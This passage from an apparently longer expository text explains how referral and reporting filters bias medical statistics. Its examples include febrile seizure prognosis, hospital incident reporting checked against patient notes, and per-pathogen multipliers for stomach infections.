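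One natural assumption is that the gatekeeper is at least as likely to refer a severe event as a mild one. The severe share of all events then can't exceed the severe share in the file, so its range narrows from 0.5–99% to 0.5–34%. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* uses one-directional assumptions like this, called monotonicity assumptions, to tighten Manski's bounds on the effects of school meals.

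The assumption is reasonable for a family doctor but much less so for an organisation reporting on itself. The gatekeeper who favoured mild events referred 1 severe case and 198 mild ones. Under the same assumption, the reviewer would calculate an upper bound of 1 in 199, or 0.5%, when the true severe share is 1%. Without it, the bounds would be 0.01% and 98%, which are very wide but contain the true share.

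Bounds are most useful for the gaps that remain after reverse sampling. Suppose the reviewer draws 500 rejected cases and the gatekeeper withholds 20 of them, citing legal privilege. The other 480 contain 3 severe events. If the 20 withheld cases are all mild, the estimate is still 109 severe events in total. If they are all severe, it is 50 + 23 × 19.7 = 503. The refusals add more uncertainty than sampling error does, so a reviewer should report them along with the estimate and shouldn't replace the withheld cases with others.

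What a reviewer can use will usually depend on what the gatekeeper is willing to hand over.

| Method | What the gatekeeper must supply | What the reviewer must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | The referral probability for each kind of case, none of them zero | Practice matches the stated probabilities, and no other relevant trait affects referral |
| Proband method | All the siblings of each referred case, and which of them doctors also referred | Affected siblings come forward independently |
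| Reverse sampling | A list of all logged cases, and the full record of any case the reviewer draws | The log is complete and the records are genuine |
| Begg-Greenes correction | The number of rejected cases, and the results of checks on some of them | The checked rejects are typical of the others |
| Heckman's model | Basic traits of every case, including those held back | Unrecorded influences are jointly normal, and something affects referral but not severity |
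| Manski's bounds | The total number of cases | The severity scale has a known minimum and maximum |

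## Patients referred from the community to specialist clinics

Febrile seizures, the convulsions that some young children have during a fever, show how far a referral filter can distort a prognosis. According to the Epilepsy Society (2020), between 2% and 4% of children have at least one by the age of five. For a long time, researchers gave very different estimates of how likely these children were to have seizures without a fever later on, depending on where they had found their patients.

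In *Sample selection and the natural history of disease* (1980), Jonas Ellenberg and Karin Nelson compared 24 follow-up studies of children. According to Gehlbach's *Selection Bias in Clinical Research* (1985), they classed a study as clinic-based if the children came from hospital clinics or specialty referral units, and as population-based if they came from a general population, such as a community sample or the members of a large prepaid health plan.

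| | Clinic-based | Population-based |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 18 | 6 |
| Median risk of later seizures without fever | 17% | 3% |
| Range | Up to 65% | 1.5% to 4.6% |

The 65% came from a centre that evaluated children with developmental problems. Selection doesn't have to be extreme to raise the rate from 3% to 17%. This happens if children who go on to have seizures without fever are 6.6 times as likely as the others to end up in a clinic's sample. A rate of 65% would require a ratio of 60.

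Length of follow-up could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. ILAE (2015), a set of lecture notes from the International League Against Epilepsy, gives rates of 7% to 40% for hospital series. It also describes a study outside the clinics in which the risk rose from 2% at age five to 7% at age 25, which is only the bottom of the hospital range.

Hospitals were more likely to admit children with worse seizures. In a British study of children born in one week of 1970, a quarter of those with febrile seizures had a complex one, meaning that it was prolonged, affected only part of the body or recurred during the same illness. Hospitals admitted 78% of the children with complex seizures and a smaller proportion of those with simple ones, according to the ILAE notes.

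But the known risk factors don't seem strong enough to produce the clinics' figures. *Febrile convulsions* (Erenberg, 1984) summarises an American project that followed the children of about 54,000 pregnancies to age seven. The project identified three risk factors for epilepsy: an earlier neurological or developmental abnormality, a complex seizure, and a parent or sibling with seizures without fever. Of the children with febrile seizures, 94% had at most one of these factors, and 1% to 2% of that group developed epilepsy. Of the 6% with two or three, 10% did.

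If doctors were ten times as likely to refer the high-risk children, about 5% of a clinic's patients would have epilepsy. If doctors referred only high-risk children, 10% would. The clinics' median was 17%, which suggests that doctors were also selecting on something else, though the comparison is rough because some studies counted a single later seizure and others counted only epilepsy. Doctors may have been selecting on the outcome itself, because family doctors refer children who have already had a seizure without a fever to neurologists.

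### What the lower risk did to treatment

In a 1975 survey that Erenberg cites, most paediatricians treated febrile seizures with intermittent phenobarbital, a sedating anticonvulsant. In May 1980, a US National Institutes of Health conference recommended continuous treatment only for children with known risk factors, which Erenberg took to mean a small percentage. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Febrile Seizures* (2008) went further and advised against both continuous and intermittent anticonvulsants for simple febrile seizures. It put the risk of epilepsy by age seven in these children at about 1%, the same as in the general population.

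The prognosis matters so much because the drugs often cause side effects. No study has shown that treating febrile seizures prevents epilepsy. Even if phenobarbital prevented every later case, 17 of 100 treated children would benefit at the clinics' median rate, but only 3 at the population rate. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, 20 to 40 would have behavioural side effects such as irritability and hyperactivity.

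Ellenberg and Nelson's comparison was only one reason for the change. Doctors also learned that phenobarbital at the standard dose takes more than a week to reach a stable level, by which time the fever is over. Practice was slow to follow the evidence. *Febrile seizures* (1989), a review, describes management that still varied widely between specialties.

Gehlbach gives a second example, swollen lymph nodes, in which the filter is a biopsy. In one medical-centre series, 64 of the 85 patients who had a diagnostic biopsy had cancer. In a family practice, Williamson reviewed 249 patients with swollen nodes over five years and found two cancers. About seven of his patients (3%) needed a biopsy. If biopsies found both cancers, more than a quarter of his biopsies found cancer, although fewer than 1% of his patients had it.

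Clinic studies are still useful. Verity, in *Do seizures damage the brain?*, points out that a clinic can examine each patient carefully, with the latest imaging, which is rarely possible in a study of thousands. Clinic studies can therefore be good for describing severe cases, even if they are poor for estimating what proportion of all cases are severe.

### Incontinence from the community to the hospital

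Few people who feel ill reach a specialist. Gehlbach cites a classic estimate that, of 1,000 people in a community, 250 consult a physician in a given month, 9 enter a community hospital and 1 reaches a referral centre. Severity is only one reason for referral. Scott and Campbell (2018) write in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* that about 10% of primary care visits lead to a referral, and that up to half of these referrals relate to uncertainty about the diagnosis. Specialists' patients may therefore be harder to diagnose, as well as more severely ill, than most ill people in the community.

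*The Journey of Incontinent Women from Community to University Clinic* (Hunskaar, 1996) shows which traits change at which stage of selection. The Norwegian study compared 535 women with urinary incontinence from a community survey, 105 in general practice and 228 at a university hospital.

| Trait | From community to general practice | From general practice to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Patients were older than in the community | Patients were younger than in the community |
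| Urge symptoms (a sudden, strong need to urinate) | Associated with seeking help | Associated with referral |
| Severity and perceived impact | Rose; associated with seeking help | Rose again; not associated with referral |
| Duration, frequency and amount of leakage | Rose | Rose again; not associated with referral |

Hunskaar found that only age and urge symptoms were associated with referral by general practitioners, although the hospital had the most severe cases. Much of the sorting by severity seems to have happened earlier, when women decided whether to see a doctor. If so, a reviewer who studied only the doctors' referral habits would miss the main selection step.

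That reading is uncertain because the researchers studied three separate groups of women rather than following one group from stage to stage, and a sample of 105 could easily be too small to reveal a moderate preference for severe cases. It would also be odd for severity to rise between general practice and hospital if referral had nothing to do with it.

The patients' age shifted in opposite directions at the two stages. A general practitioner would think incontinent women are older than they really are, and a hospital specialist would think they are younger. Comparing only the hospital with the community would miss the older group seen in general practice.

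### Traits that didn't differ in eating disorders

Bulimia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people binge eat and then try to avoid gaining weight, for example by vomiting or fasting. Most people who have it are not in treatment. *Bias and Bulimia Nervosa* (Fairburn, Welch and colleagues, 1996) compared 60 consecutive women whom doctors had referred to specialist care with 83 recruited directly from the community.

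| Trait | Clinic patients compared with community cases |
|---|---|
| Severity of the eating disorder | More severe |
| Social functioning | Much more impaired |
| Body weight | Lower |
| Family history of obesity | Weaker |
| Duration of the disorder | No difference |
| General psychiatric disturbance | No difference |
| Demographic characteristics | Similar |

The first two rows fit the usual pattern of a filter that concentrates the worst cases. But women prone to obesity were underrepresented at the clinic, and Fairburn and colleagues cite evidence that these women have a poorer prognosis. The clinic patients were therefore worse off on arrival but had a better outlook in this respect than the women outside. A doctor who adjusted every clinic figure towards "milder" would adjust the figure for proneness to obesity in the wrong direction.

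Where the study found no difference between the groups, one may still exist, because a comparison of 60 people with 83 would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

In *Bias in binge eating disorder*, Wilfley, Pike and colleagues found a similar pattern in a related condition. People with more severe bingeing or social difficulties were more likely to seek treatment, and treatment-seeking also differed by ethnicity. Psychiatric distress and additional psychiatric disorders did not make people more likely to seek treatment. The researchers concluded that clinic samples had not biased earlier estimates of how often binge eating disorder occurs alongside other psychiatric disorders. Berkson's bias would predict the opposite, since a person with two disorders has two reasons to seek treatment. Each trait therefore has to be checked separately for bias in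 clinic samples.

### The clinician's illusion

A clinic can give a misleading picture of a condition even if it accepts everyone. Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen described why in *The Clinician's Illusion* (1984), a paper on why clinicians and researchers disagreed about the long-term outlook for conditions such as schizophrenia, alcoholism and opiate addiction. Clinicians see people who are currently ill, so they are much more likely to see someone who is ill for ten years than someone who recovers in a month.

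Suppose 120 people a year develop a disorder, and all of them attend the same clinic for as long as they are ill.

| Course of illness | New patients per year | Duration | Patients on any given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 108 | 1 month | 9 |
| Long | 12 | 10 years | 120 |

Nine out of ten people recover within a month and the rest are ill for ten years, but 93% of the patients in the clinic on any given day have the ten-year form. The average illness lasts 12.9 months among new patients and 112 months among those in the clinic that day. The covariance formula gives the same result: because the chance of being in the clinic is proportional to duration, the average among current patients equals the average among new patients plus the variance of duration among new patients divided by their average.

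The remedy is to follow everyone who falls ill in a given year, including those who soon stop coming. If that is impossible, weighting each current patient by one divided by the total duration of the illness also works. The 120 long cases then count as 1 in total and the 9 short ones as 9, which restores the true ratio. But nobody knows how long a current patient's illness will last.

This illusion adds to the effect of referral. According to the ILAE notes, about two-thirds of children with febrile seizures only ever have one. A neurologist may see such a child once, but will have many visits over the years from a child who develops epilepsy. The women in the bulimia study, however, were consecutive referrals, so each counted once however long she stayed in treatment. That may be one reason the clinic group had not been ill longer than the community group.

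### Symptoms and diseases after referral

Doctors learn which symptoms point to which diseases largely from specialists, who see referred patients. Knottnerus, Knipschild and Sturmans (1985), in *Symptomatologie en selectiebias*, a Dutch article on general practice, show how relying on these patients can make an unrelated symptom and disease appear linked. Their example is tiredness and anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. Textbooks call tiredness a leading symptom of anaemia, but population surveys had found little or no connection when the anaemia was moderate.

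In an invented population of 100,000, 10% of people are tired and, independently, 5% are anaemic. In a given period, 20% of the tired people and 10% of the others see their doctor. The doctor has learned that anaemia causes tiredness, so orders a blood test for 80% of the tired patients and 8% of the rest.

| | Tired | Not tired |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| See the doctor | 2,000 | 9,000 |
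| Have a blood test | 1,600 | 720 |
| Turn out to be anaemic | 80 | 36 |

Of the 116 patients with a diagnosis of anaemia, 69% are tired, compared with 18% of the doctor's other patients and 10% of the population. Even a doctor who makes a formal comparison would therefore find a strong link between anaemia and tiredness. The correct comparison is with patients who had the test and were not anaemic. Of these, 69% are also tired, because the doctor chose them in the same way. The invented testing rates are plausible. At a diagnostic centre in Maastricht, 84% of the tired patients whom general practitioners sent for tests had their haemoglobin checked, compared with 20% of people who came for a general check-up.

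The doctor now refers some of the anaemic patients to a specialist. The specialist sees that about two-thirds of them are tired, and may then teach future doctors that anaemia makes people tired. Knottnerus and colleagues describe this process as circular, since doctors teach an association that they themselves created.

The specialist is less able than the general practitioner to discover the mistake, because most patients with normal blood tests were not referred. One solution is to trace everyone who had the test at the practice. Another is to test the specialist's other patients and apply inverse-probability weights. In the example, this gives the right answer, which is that 18% of all the anaemic patients who saw the general practitioner are tired, the same as among those without anaemia.

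But specialists seldom know the referral probabilities. If a doctor is also more likely to refer anaemic patients who are tired, each of the four combinations of tiredness and anaemia has its own referral probability. In *Symptoms and selection bias*, Knottnerus called correction "almost impossible after referral".

### When unrelated referrals help

Knottnerus and colleagues propose that the specialist study patients whom the doctor referred for a reason other than anaemia, such as an eye operation, without checking their haemoglobin. The specialist tests all of them and compares those who are anaemic with those who are not. In the example, 4.6% of each group are tired, so the false link between anaemia and tiredness disappears.

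The method works because the doctor didn't know who was anaemic. An untested tired patient had the same chance of reaching the eye clinic with or without anaemia, so the filter removed the same share of tired people from both groups. It removed many of them, which is why 4.6% is far below the 10% in the population. Such patients therefore can't show how common the symptom is among people with the disease, and Knottnerus (1987), in *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral*, recommends using them only to estimate odds ratios and predictive values (the chance of disease given the symptom).

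Changing the invented example shows how easily the method can fail. Tiredness and anaemia are still unrelated in every row below, so the two percentages should match.

| Situation | Tired, among the anaemic | Tired, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| The method works as intended | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| The specialist can't tell who has already had a normal test | 4.6% | 18.2% |
| The doctor also tests half of the anaemic patients who aren't tired, because they look pale | 8.2% | 4.6% |
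| Tiredness and anaemia are separate reasons for referral | 8.6% | 19.5% |

In the second row, the comparison group includes many tired patients whose blood tests were normal, so tiredness seems to protect against anaemia. Knottnerus and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that doctors list every earlier test in the referral letter, including those with normal results.

The bias in the third row is harder to guard against, because a doctor's hunch may never appear in a letter. The doctor tested patients who looked pale, which removed from the group many anaemic patients who weren't tired. Tired patients therefore make up a larger share of the anaemic patients who remain.

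The last row uses the admission chances from the diabetes and gallbladder example as referral chances for tiredness and anaemia. This could happen if anaemia made some patients breathless and the doctor sent them to a heart specialist without a blood test. The result is Berkson's bias again, so the reason for referral has to be unrelated to the disease, not just given a different name. An eye clinic could also fail this requirement if many of its patients had diabetes, which can lead to both anaemia and tiredness.

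The patients who remain also tend to have less advanced disease, because doctors will already have tested the obvious cases. If only severe anaemia causes tiredness, the method could miss the connection. Knottnerus and colleagues see this as an advantage, because general practitioners know least about the less obvious cases. They were already using the approach to study indigestion and gallstones.

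Even when every condition holds, the numbers can be very small. If the doctor refers 2% of the untested patients, the specialist receives about nine with undiscovered anaemia from the population of 100,000. The expected number who are also tired is 0.4, so collecting 20 such patients would take a population of five million.

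## Hospital incident reports checked against patient records

When something goes wrong on a hospital ward, a nurse or doctor who knows about it should fill in an incident form. The hospital's safety office relies heavily on these forms, so ward staff act as gatekeepers. They also keep notes on every patient, which often show a fall, an infection or an abrupt change of treatment even if nobody filled in a form. Researchers can therefore use reverse sampling, with the notes in place of a complete log. They draw patients at random, read their notes, and check which incidents were also reported to the safety office.

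In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) checked incident reports against patient records for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then examined the 448 records with at least one sign. They counted any unintended event that resulted from care and harmed, or could have harmed, the patient.

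| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found it in the notes | 33 | 270 | 303 |
| Reviewers did not find it | 21 | Unknown | |
| Total | 54 | | |

Staff had reported 54 of the 324 known incidents (17%). They reported harmful incidents less often than harmless ones, 6 of 136 (4%) compared with 48 of 188 (26%). In 110 admissions at least one incident harmed the patient, and staff had reported a harmful incident in only six of these admissions (5%). Harmful incidents therefore made up 42% of the known total but only 11% of the reports that reached the hospital's safety office. This is the opposite of the bias at specialist clinics, which see a disproportionate share of severe cases.

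Staff could have produced this pattern without hiding anything. All 54 reports concerned types of incident that the hospital always expected staff to report, such as falls, pressure ulcers and drug errors. Staff reported none of the 44 infections or 85 unplanned readmissions, which were outside that group, and some hospitals report infections through a separate system. But staff also reported only 54 of the 139 incidents that they were always expected to report. More than half of their reports were about falls, which made up 16% of the known incidents.

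The study covered a single hospital, though not an obviously bad one. Sari and colleagues note that it sent many reports to the national system and that its mix of incident types resembled that of 230 other NHS organisations.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

The empty cell in the table stands for incidents that staff did not report and reviewers did not find. Capture-recapture estimates their number from the overlap between the two lists:

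> estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both

Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of the next catch has marks. The same method can estimate how many incidents both staff and reviewers missed. The reviewers found 33 of the 54 incidents that staff reported, or 61%. If they also found 61% of all incidents, the 303 they found imply a total of 303 × 54 ÷ 33 = 496. Since 324 incidents are known, both groups would have missed 172, and staff would have reported 11% of all incidents rather than 17%. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 400 to 600.

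The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that reviewers are equally likely to find an incident whether or not staff reported it. Conspicuous events break this assumption. A patient who falls in front of two nurses will probably appear in both the notes and the incident forms, while a slightly wrong dose may appear in neither. A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 incidents shows the effect.

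| | True number | In the notes | Reported | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 |
| Inconspicuous | 900 | 450 | 18 | 9 | 900 |
| All together | 1,000 | 540 | 98 | 81 | 653 |

The formula gives the right answer in the first two rows because the lists are independent within each type. Pooling the types makes the estimate too low by a third. The reviewers found 83% of the reported incidents, because most of those were conspicuous, but only 54% of all incidents, so they seem more thorough than they were. Whenever conspicuous events inflate the overlap between the lists, the estimate is too low.

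The remedy is to estimate the total for each type of incident separately and add the results. For falls in the English hospital, this gives an estimate of 56, compared with 52 known falls, so the two lists together probably missed very few. For drug problems, it gives an estimate of about 67, compared with 24 known. But only two drug problems were on both lists, and a third match would have cut the estimate to 44.

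Dependence between the two sources can also make the estimate too high. If staff who fill in a form then leave the incident out of the notes, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens if researchers fail to recognise that two differently worded entries describe one incident.

The figure of 496 may be too high for another reason. It assumes that the reviewers found 61% of every type of incident, but that percentage comes only from types that staff reported. An unplanned readmission is hard to miss in the notes, so the reviewers may have found nearly all of those. Restricting the calculation to the types that staff should always report gives 193 incidents, compared with 139 known, but it gives no estimate for the other types.

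The reviewers may have missed few harmful incidents. They found all six that staff had reported, and the 21 incidents they overlooked were all minor. Applied to these six, the formula implies that no harmful incidents are missing, but six is too few to rely on. Reviewers who find only 61% of harmful incidents would still find all six about one time in twenty.

### American hospitals

Reading notes in full takes a lot of time, so some hospitals use a shortcut called the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers check a patient's chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate further only if they find one. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with two less laborious methods, voluntary reporting by staff and Patient Safety Indicators,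 which a computer derives from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The study covered 795 patients from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes.

| Method | Adverse events detected | Share of the 393 known |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The three counts add up to 393, which suggests that Classen and colleagues credited each event to a single method. If so, the table doesn't show the overlap between methods that a capture-recapture estimate needs. As a separate check, a local team at one of the hospitals read every available record on the same patients. Measured against that team's findings, the trigger tool identified 95% of the patients who had an adverse event, the indicators 6%, and voluntary reports none.

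The 1% figure is low partly because the study defined harm broadly. It counted any unintended injury from care that needed at least extra monitoring or treatment, preventable or not, and 227 of the 393 events were in the mildest category. Few nurses would report a passing side effect. But the definition doesn't fully explain the low figure, because staff had reported only 4 of the 166 more serious events. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study, so an outside test is stronger evidence.

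*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by HHS OIG, the office that audits the US Department of Health and Human Services, compared incident reports with patient records. Reviewers, including nurses using a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, read the records of a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The reviewers found 302 events that had harmed a patient, and the office asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded them. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14% (95% interval 10% to 18%). The true figure could be somewhat higher, since the office asked two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost reports or been unwilling to release them.

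Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. But they had reported about the same share of all events that caused lasting or serious harm (13%) as of those that caused temporary harm (14%). Other hospitals may therefore not share the English hospital's bias towards reporting harmless incidents. Still, neither American study suggests that staff reliably report the worst cases.

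Whether staff reported an event depended much more on its type than on its severity. They had reported all five falls that caused an injury, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Falls therefore made up 12.5% of the reports and 1.7% of the harm. Administrators told HHS OIG they worried that underreporting could draw money towards sudden, visible events such as falls and away from slower ones such as blood clots.

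The latest follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), covers patients discharged in October 2018. According to a companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals had captured 94 (35%) of the 266 harmful events they responded about. They had not captured 49%. The office couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

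Both ends of that range are well above the 14% of a decade earlier, and HHS OIG sees signs of improvement. But the newer figure also includes events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reporting. Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Much of the increase may have come from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it. As in 2012, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

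Hospitals are also gatekeepers for outside bodies, because they pass on only some of the events they capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5. They also volunteered 7 others, so 12 of the 266 harmful events reached an outside body. That count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which are confidential by law. State rules required hospitals to report 8 of the captured events, and they reported 1. Of the 7 they did not report, 2 had contributed to a patient's death and 2 had caused permanent harm.

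### Why staff do not report

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators, not the staff who had failed to report the events, explained why reports were missing. The administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. The reasons they gave most often were that nobody had made a visible error, that the harm was an expected side effect, or that it was slight. They also mentioned harm so common that staff had grown used to it, and symptoms that appeared only after the patient went home. Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually reported. The administrators suspected that staff had lacked the time to report these or had assumed that a colleague would.

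Sari and colleagues list reasons why staff don't report incidents, drawn from earlier research that included surveys of doctors and nurses. Like the administrators, they cite lack of time, but they also cite lack of feedback and fear of shame, blame, litigation or professional censure. Fear is not among the administrators' main explanations. The administrators may have been right about these particular events, but an administrator may also find it easier to say that staff were confused than that staff were afraid.

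The 2025 answers again suggest that events were missed mostly because of how staff defined harm. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm. In another 20%, according to TechTarget, they could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease.

Each reason for not reporting removes different cases. Staff who fear blame would mainly leave out serious errors that investigators could trace to one person. Staff who believe that only errors count would leave out complications of correct treatment, however grave. Four patients in the 2012 sample died of bleeding after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and none of these deaths was in an incident reporting system. Staff who lack time might leave out whatever takes longest to describe.

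HHS OIG recommended a national list of potentially reportable events, which would help staff who are unsure what to report but not those who fear the consequences. Reminding staff of the existing rules would not be enough, because even if they had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the capture rate would have risen only from 14% to 38%.

### When more reports are good news

Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said that their data were sometimes hard to interpret. More reports of one type of event could mean that it was happening more often or that staff were reporting it more fully. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events in a year and staff report 14% of them, or 140. The next year the hospital reduces harmful events to 800, but staff report 25% of them, or 200. The number of reports has risen by 43% even though harmful events fell by 20%.

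A rise in reports and a fall in patient harm could easily have the same cause. If managers stop punishing people for honest mistakes and start fixing the hazards that staff point out, staff have more reason to report and patients should suffer fewer repeats of the same accident. A regulator that ranked hospitals with the fewest reports highest would then penalise the hospital that had improved and reward one where staff had stopped filing reports.

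A high count doesn't prove that a hospital is safe, either. The English hospital had a high reporting rate, but its staff still left out nearly all the incidents that harmed patients. Finding out whether harm or reporting changed requires reviewing a random sample of notes from both years by the same method.

### Learning from reports instead of counting them

Defenders of incident reporting reasonably answer these percentages by saying that the systems exist to find causes, not to measure rates. A single report of two drugs with nearly identical labels is enough to show the hazard, and the hospital can separate the bottles without knowing how often people confuse them. The administrators in the 2012 study knew that their reports didn't fully show how often harm occurred. They kept relying on them because a nurse who was present can describe the circumstances and what led up to the event,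 often in more detail than other detection methods provide.

*Incident reporting and patient safety*, a BMJ editorial published with the English study, similarly argues that reporting systems should ideally be part of a wider strategy to improve care, though managing claims and complaints may dominate them in practice. Sari and colleagues also accept that the themes in the national reports could be useful, but they object to using the reports to estimate which types of incident occur and how severe they are.

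The reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses incident reports because they capture only 14% of harm. A varied 14% could be enough to discover hazards, but the reports aren't varied in the right way. If staff never report fluid overload, a hospital can't learn its causes from the reports, however carefully it analyzes falls. Deciding which hazard to tackle first also requires some idea of how common each one is, so a hospital that sets its priorities from the reports is using them to measure rates, even if it doesn't intend to.

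Hospitals also learned less from the reports than the reply suggests. Administrators told HHS OIG that the factors contributing to an event were the most useful information for safety work, but only 10 of the 19 complete report forms OIG obtained listed any of these factors. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after 5. Making few changes isn't necessarily a failure, since some events are isolated and a hospital may already have sensible precautions in place. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals in the 2025 study had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

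Outside inspectors seldom check what the reports leave out. In 2012 the organizations that accredit American hospitals said they looked at how a hospital used its information about harm, and would examine how it collected that information only if they noticed a problem. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare make sure inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm. The office's tracker lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

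### Harm that nobody wrote down

Largely the same people write the notes and decide whether to fill in an incident form. If a nurse doesn't notice that a patient received the wrong dose, the error will probably appear in neither place. This dependence between the two lists lowers a capture-recapture estimate, and sorting incidents by type can't fix it because unnoticed errors are missing from both. The true number of minor incidents in the English hospital could therefore be well above 496, even if that figure overstates the readmissions and infections.

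Classen and colleagues also describe their count as a probable minimum and note that researchers who observe care directly find more adverse events than those who read the records afterwards. The notes can also be ambiguous. When two doctors in the English study independently read the same 90 records, at least one saw an incident in 32, but they agreed on only 23 of those. A reporting rate calculated from the notes therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement as well as on what the staff wrote down.

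## Stomach infections that reach national statistics

Most people with a stomach infection recover at home and leave no record, so researchers can't find the missing cases in files as they do in hospitals. British researchers instead recruited thousands of healthy people, waited for some of them to fall ill, and compared their rate of illness with the rate in the national statistics. The ratio of the two rates gives the referral probability, and epidemiologists call the corresponding weight, which is the inverse of that probability, a multiplier.

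A stomach infection enters the national statistics only if the patient sees a general practitioner, the doctor asks for a stool sample, a laboratory finds a pathogen in it, and the laboratory reports the result to the national surveillance centre. *Study of infectious intestinal disease in England* (Wheeler, Sethi and colleagues, 1999) counted cases at each of these four stages between 1993 and 1996. In 36 practices, the researchers recorded what happened to patients with diarrhoea or vomiting without asking the doctors to change how they worked.

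| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ill in the community | About 27,500 | |
| Saw a general practitioner | 4,747 | 17% |
| Doctor requested a stool sample | 1,262 | 27% |
| Laboratory found a pathogen | 300 | 24% |
| Laboratory reported it | 208 | 69% |

The first row is estimated by multiplying the number of consultations by 5.8, the study's ratio of illnesses to consultations. Wheeler and colleagues used adjusted rates and estimated 136 community cases overall for every reported one, a referral probability of 0.7%. Even if laboratories had reported every pathogen they found, only about 1.1% of cases would have reached the national statistics.

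Doctors also differed in how often they requested samples. In the middle half of practices, the rate ranged from 13% to 36% of patients. A district at the top of that range would appear to have almost three times as many infections as one at the bottom, even if the same number of people were ill in both.

### Counting the people who stayed at home

To count illnesses, Wheeler and colleagues recruited 9,776 people chosen at random from the practices' patient lists. Each week for six months, participants returned a postcard if they had no symptoms, and those who fell ill sent in a stool sample. This gave a rate of 19.4 cases per 100 people per year. The researchers had also asked participants, when they joined, whether they had had diarrhoea in the past month. Those answers implied a rate nearly three times as high, probably because people tend to remember an illness as more recent than it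 was.

Tam, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Longitudinal study of infectious intestinal disease in the UK (IID2 study)* (2012), repeated the exercise across the United Kingdom in 2008 and 2009. They followed 6,836 people and found 274 cases per 1,000 people per year, or about 17 million cases a year nationally. For every case in the national statistics, there were 10 consultations with a general practitioner and 147 cases in the community.

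The doctors in this study were also gatekeepers for the researchers. Tam and colleagues asked 37 practices to refer every patient with a stomach infection, but only about one in six of these patients joined the study. Some doctors were too busy to refer patients, and some patients had recovered and lost interest. The researchers therefore searched the practices' computer records for the patients they had missed. They estimated each patient's chance of recruitment from age, sex, diagnostic code and practice, and weighted the recruited patients by the inverse of that chance. After weighting, the 991 patients in the analysis represented 5,546.

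The weighted data gave a rate of 17.7 consultations per 1,000 people per year, but the community cohort reported 25.3. The two estimates differed most for young children and older adults. Either the weighting did not account for some consultations or the cohort's members were unusually willing to see a doctor.

The cohort was itself self-selected, since only 9% of the people invited joined, and they were older, less deprived and more often female than the population. Tam and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and found no important differences in illness by deprivation, but volunteers could still differ from other people in how readily they report symptoms. The case definition matters even more. Including possible cases, mostly people with missing symptom details, would have raised the rate to 523 per 1,000 and the overall multiplier from 147 to about 280. The researchers preferred the lower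 figure because it agreed better with independent records of consultations and calls to a health helpline. The published 95% interval of 254 to 296 cases per 1,000 does not account for any of this uncertainty.

### A separate weight for each pathogen

The overall multiplier of 147 is a poor guide to any particular infection. The table below uses Tam and colleagues' rates, converted to cases per 100,000 people per year. The last column shows the result of multiplying every report by 147.

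| Pathogen | Reported | Community cases per report (95% interval) | Measured in the community | Estimated with one multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter | 99.7 | 9.3 (6.0–14.4) | 930 | 14,700 |
| Rotavirus | 29.6 | 43 (30–62) | 1,270 | 4,400 |
| Norovirus | 16.4 | 288 (239–346) | 4,700 | 2,400 |
| Salmonella | 13.3 | 4.7 (1.2–18.2) | 60 | 2,000 |
| Adenovirus | 5.5 | 185 (122–279) | 1,020 | 810 |
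| Astrovirus | 0.3 | 1,764 (970–3,218) | 530 | 44 |

Multiplying every pathogen's reports by the same number doesn't change their order, so Campylobacter stays first and seems to cause more than half of all stomach infections. When each pathogen has its own multiplier, Campylobacter accounts for about 3% of infections, and norovirus moves from third to first, with five times as many cases as Campylobacter. Among the ten pathogens that Tam and colleagues compared, Salmonella falls from fourth by reports to ninth in the community. A single multiplier overstates Salmonella cases by a factor of about 30.

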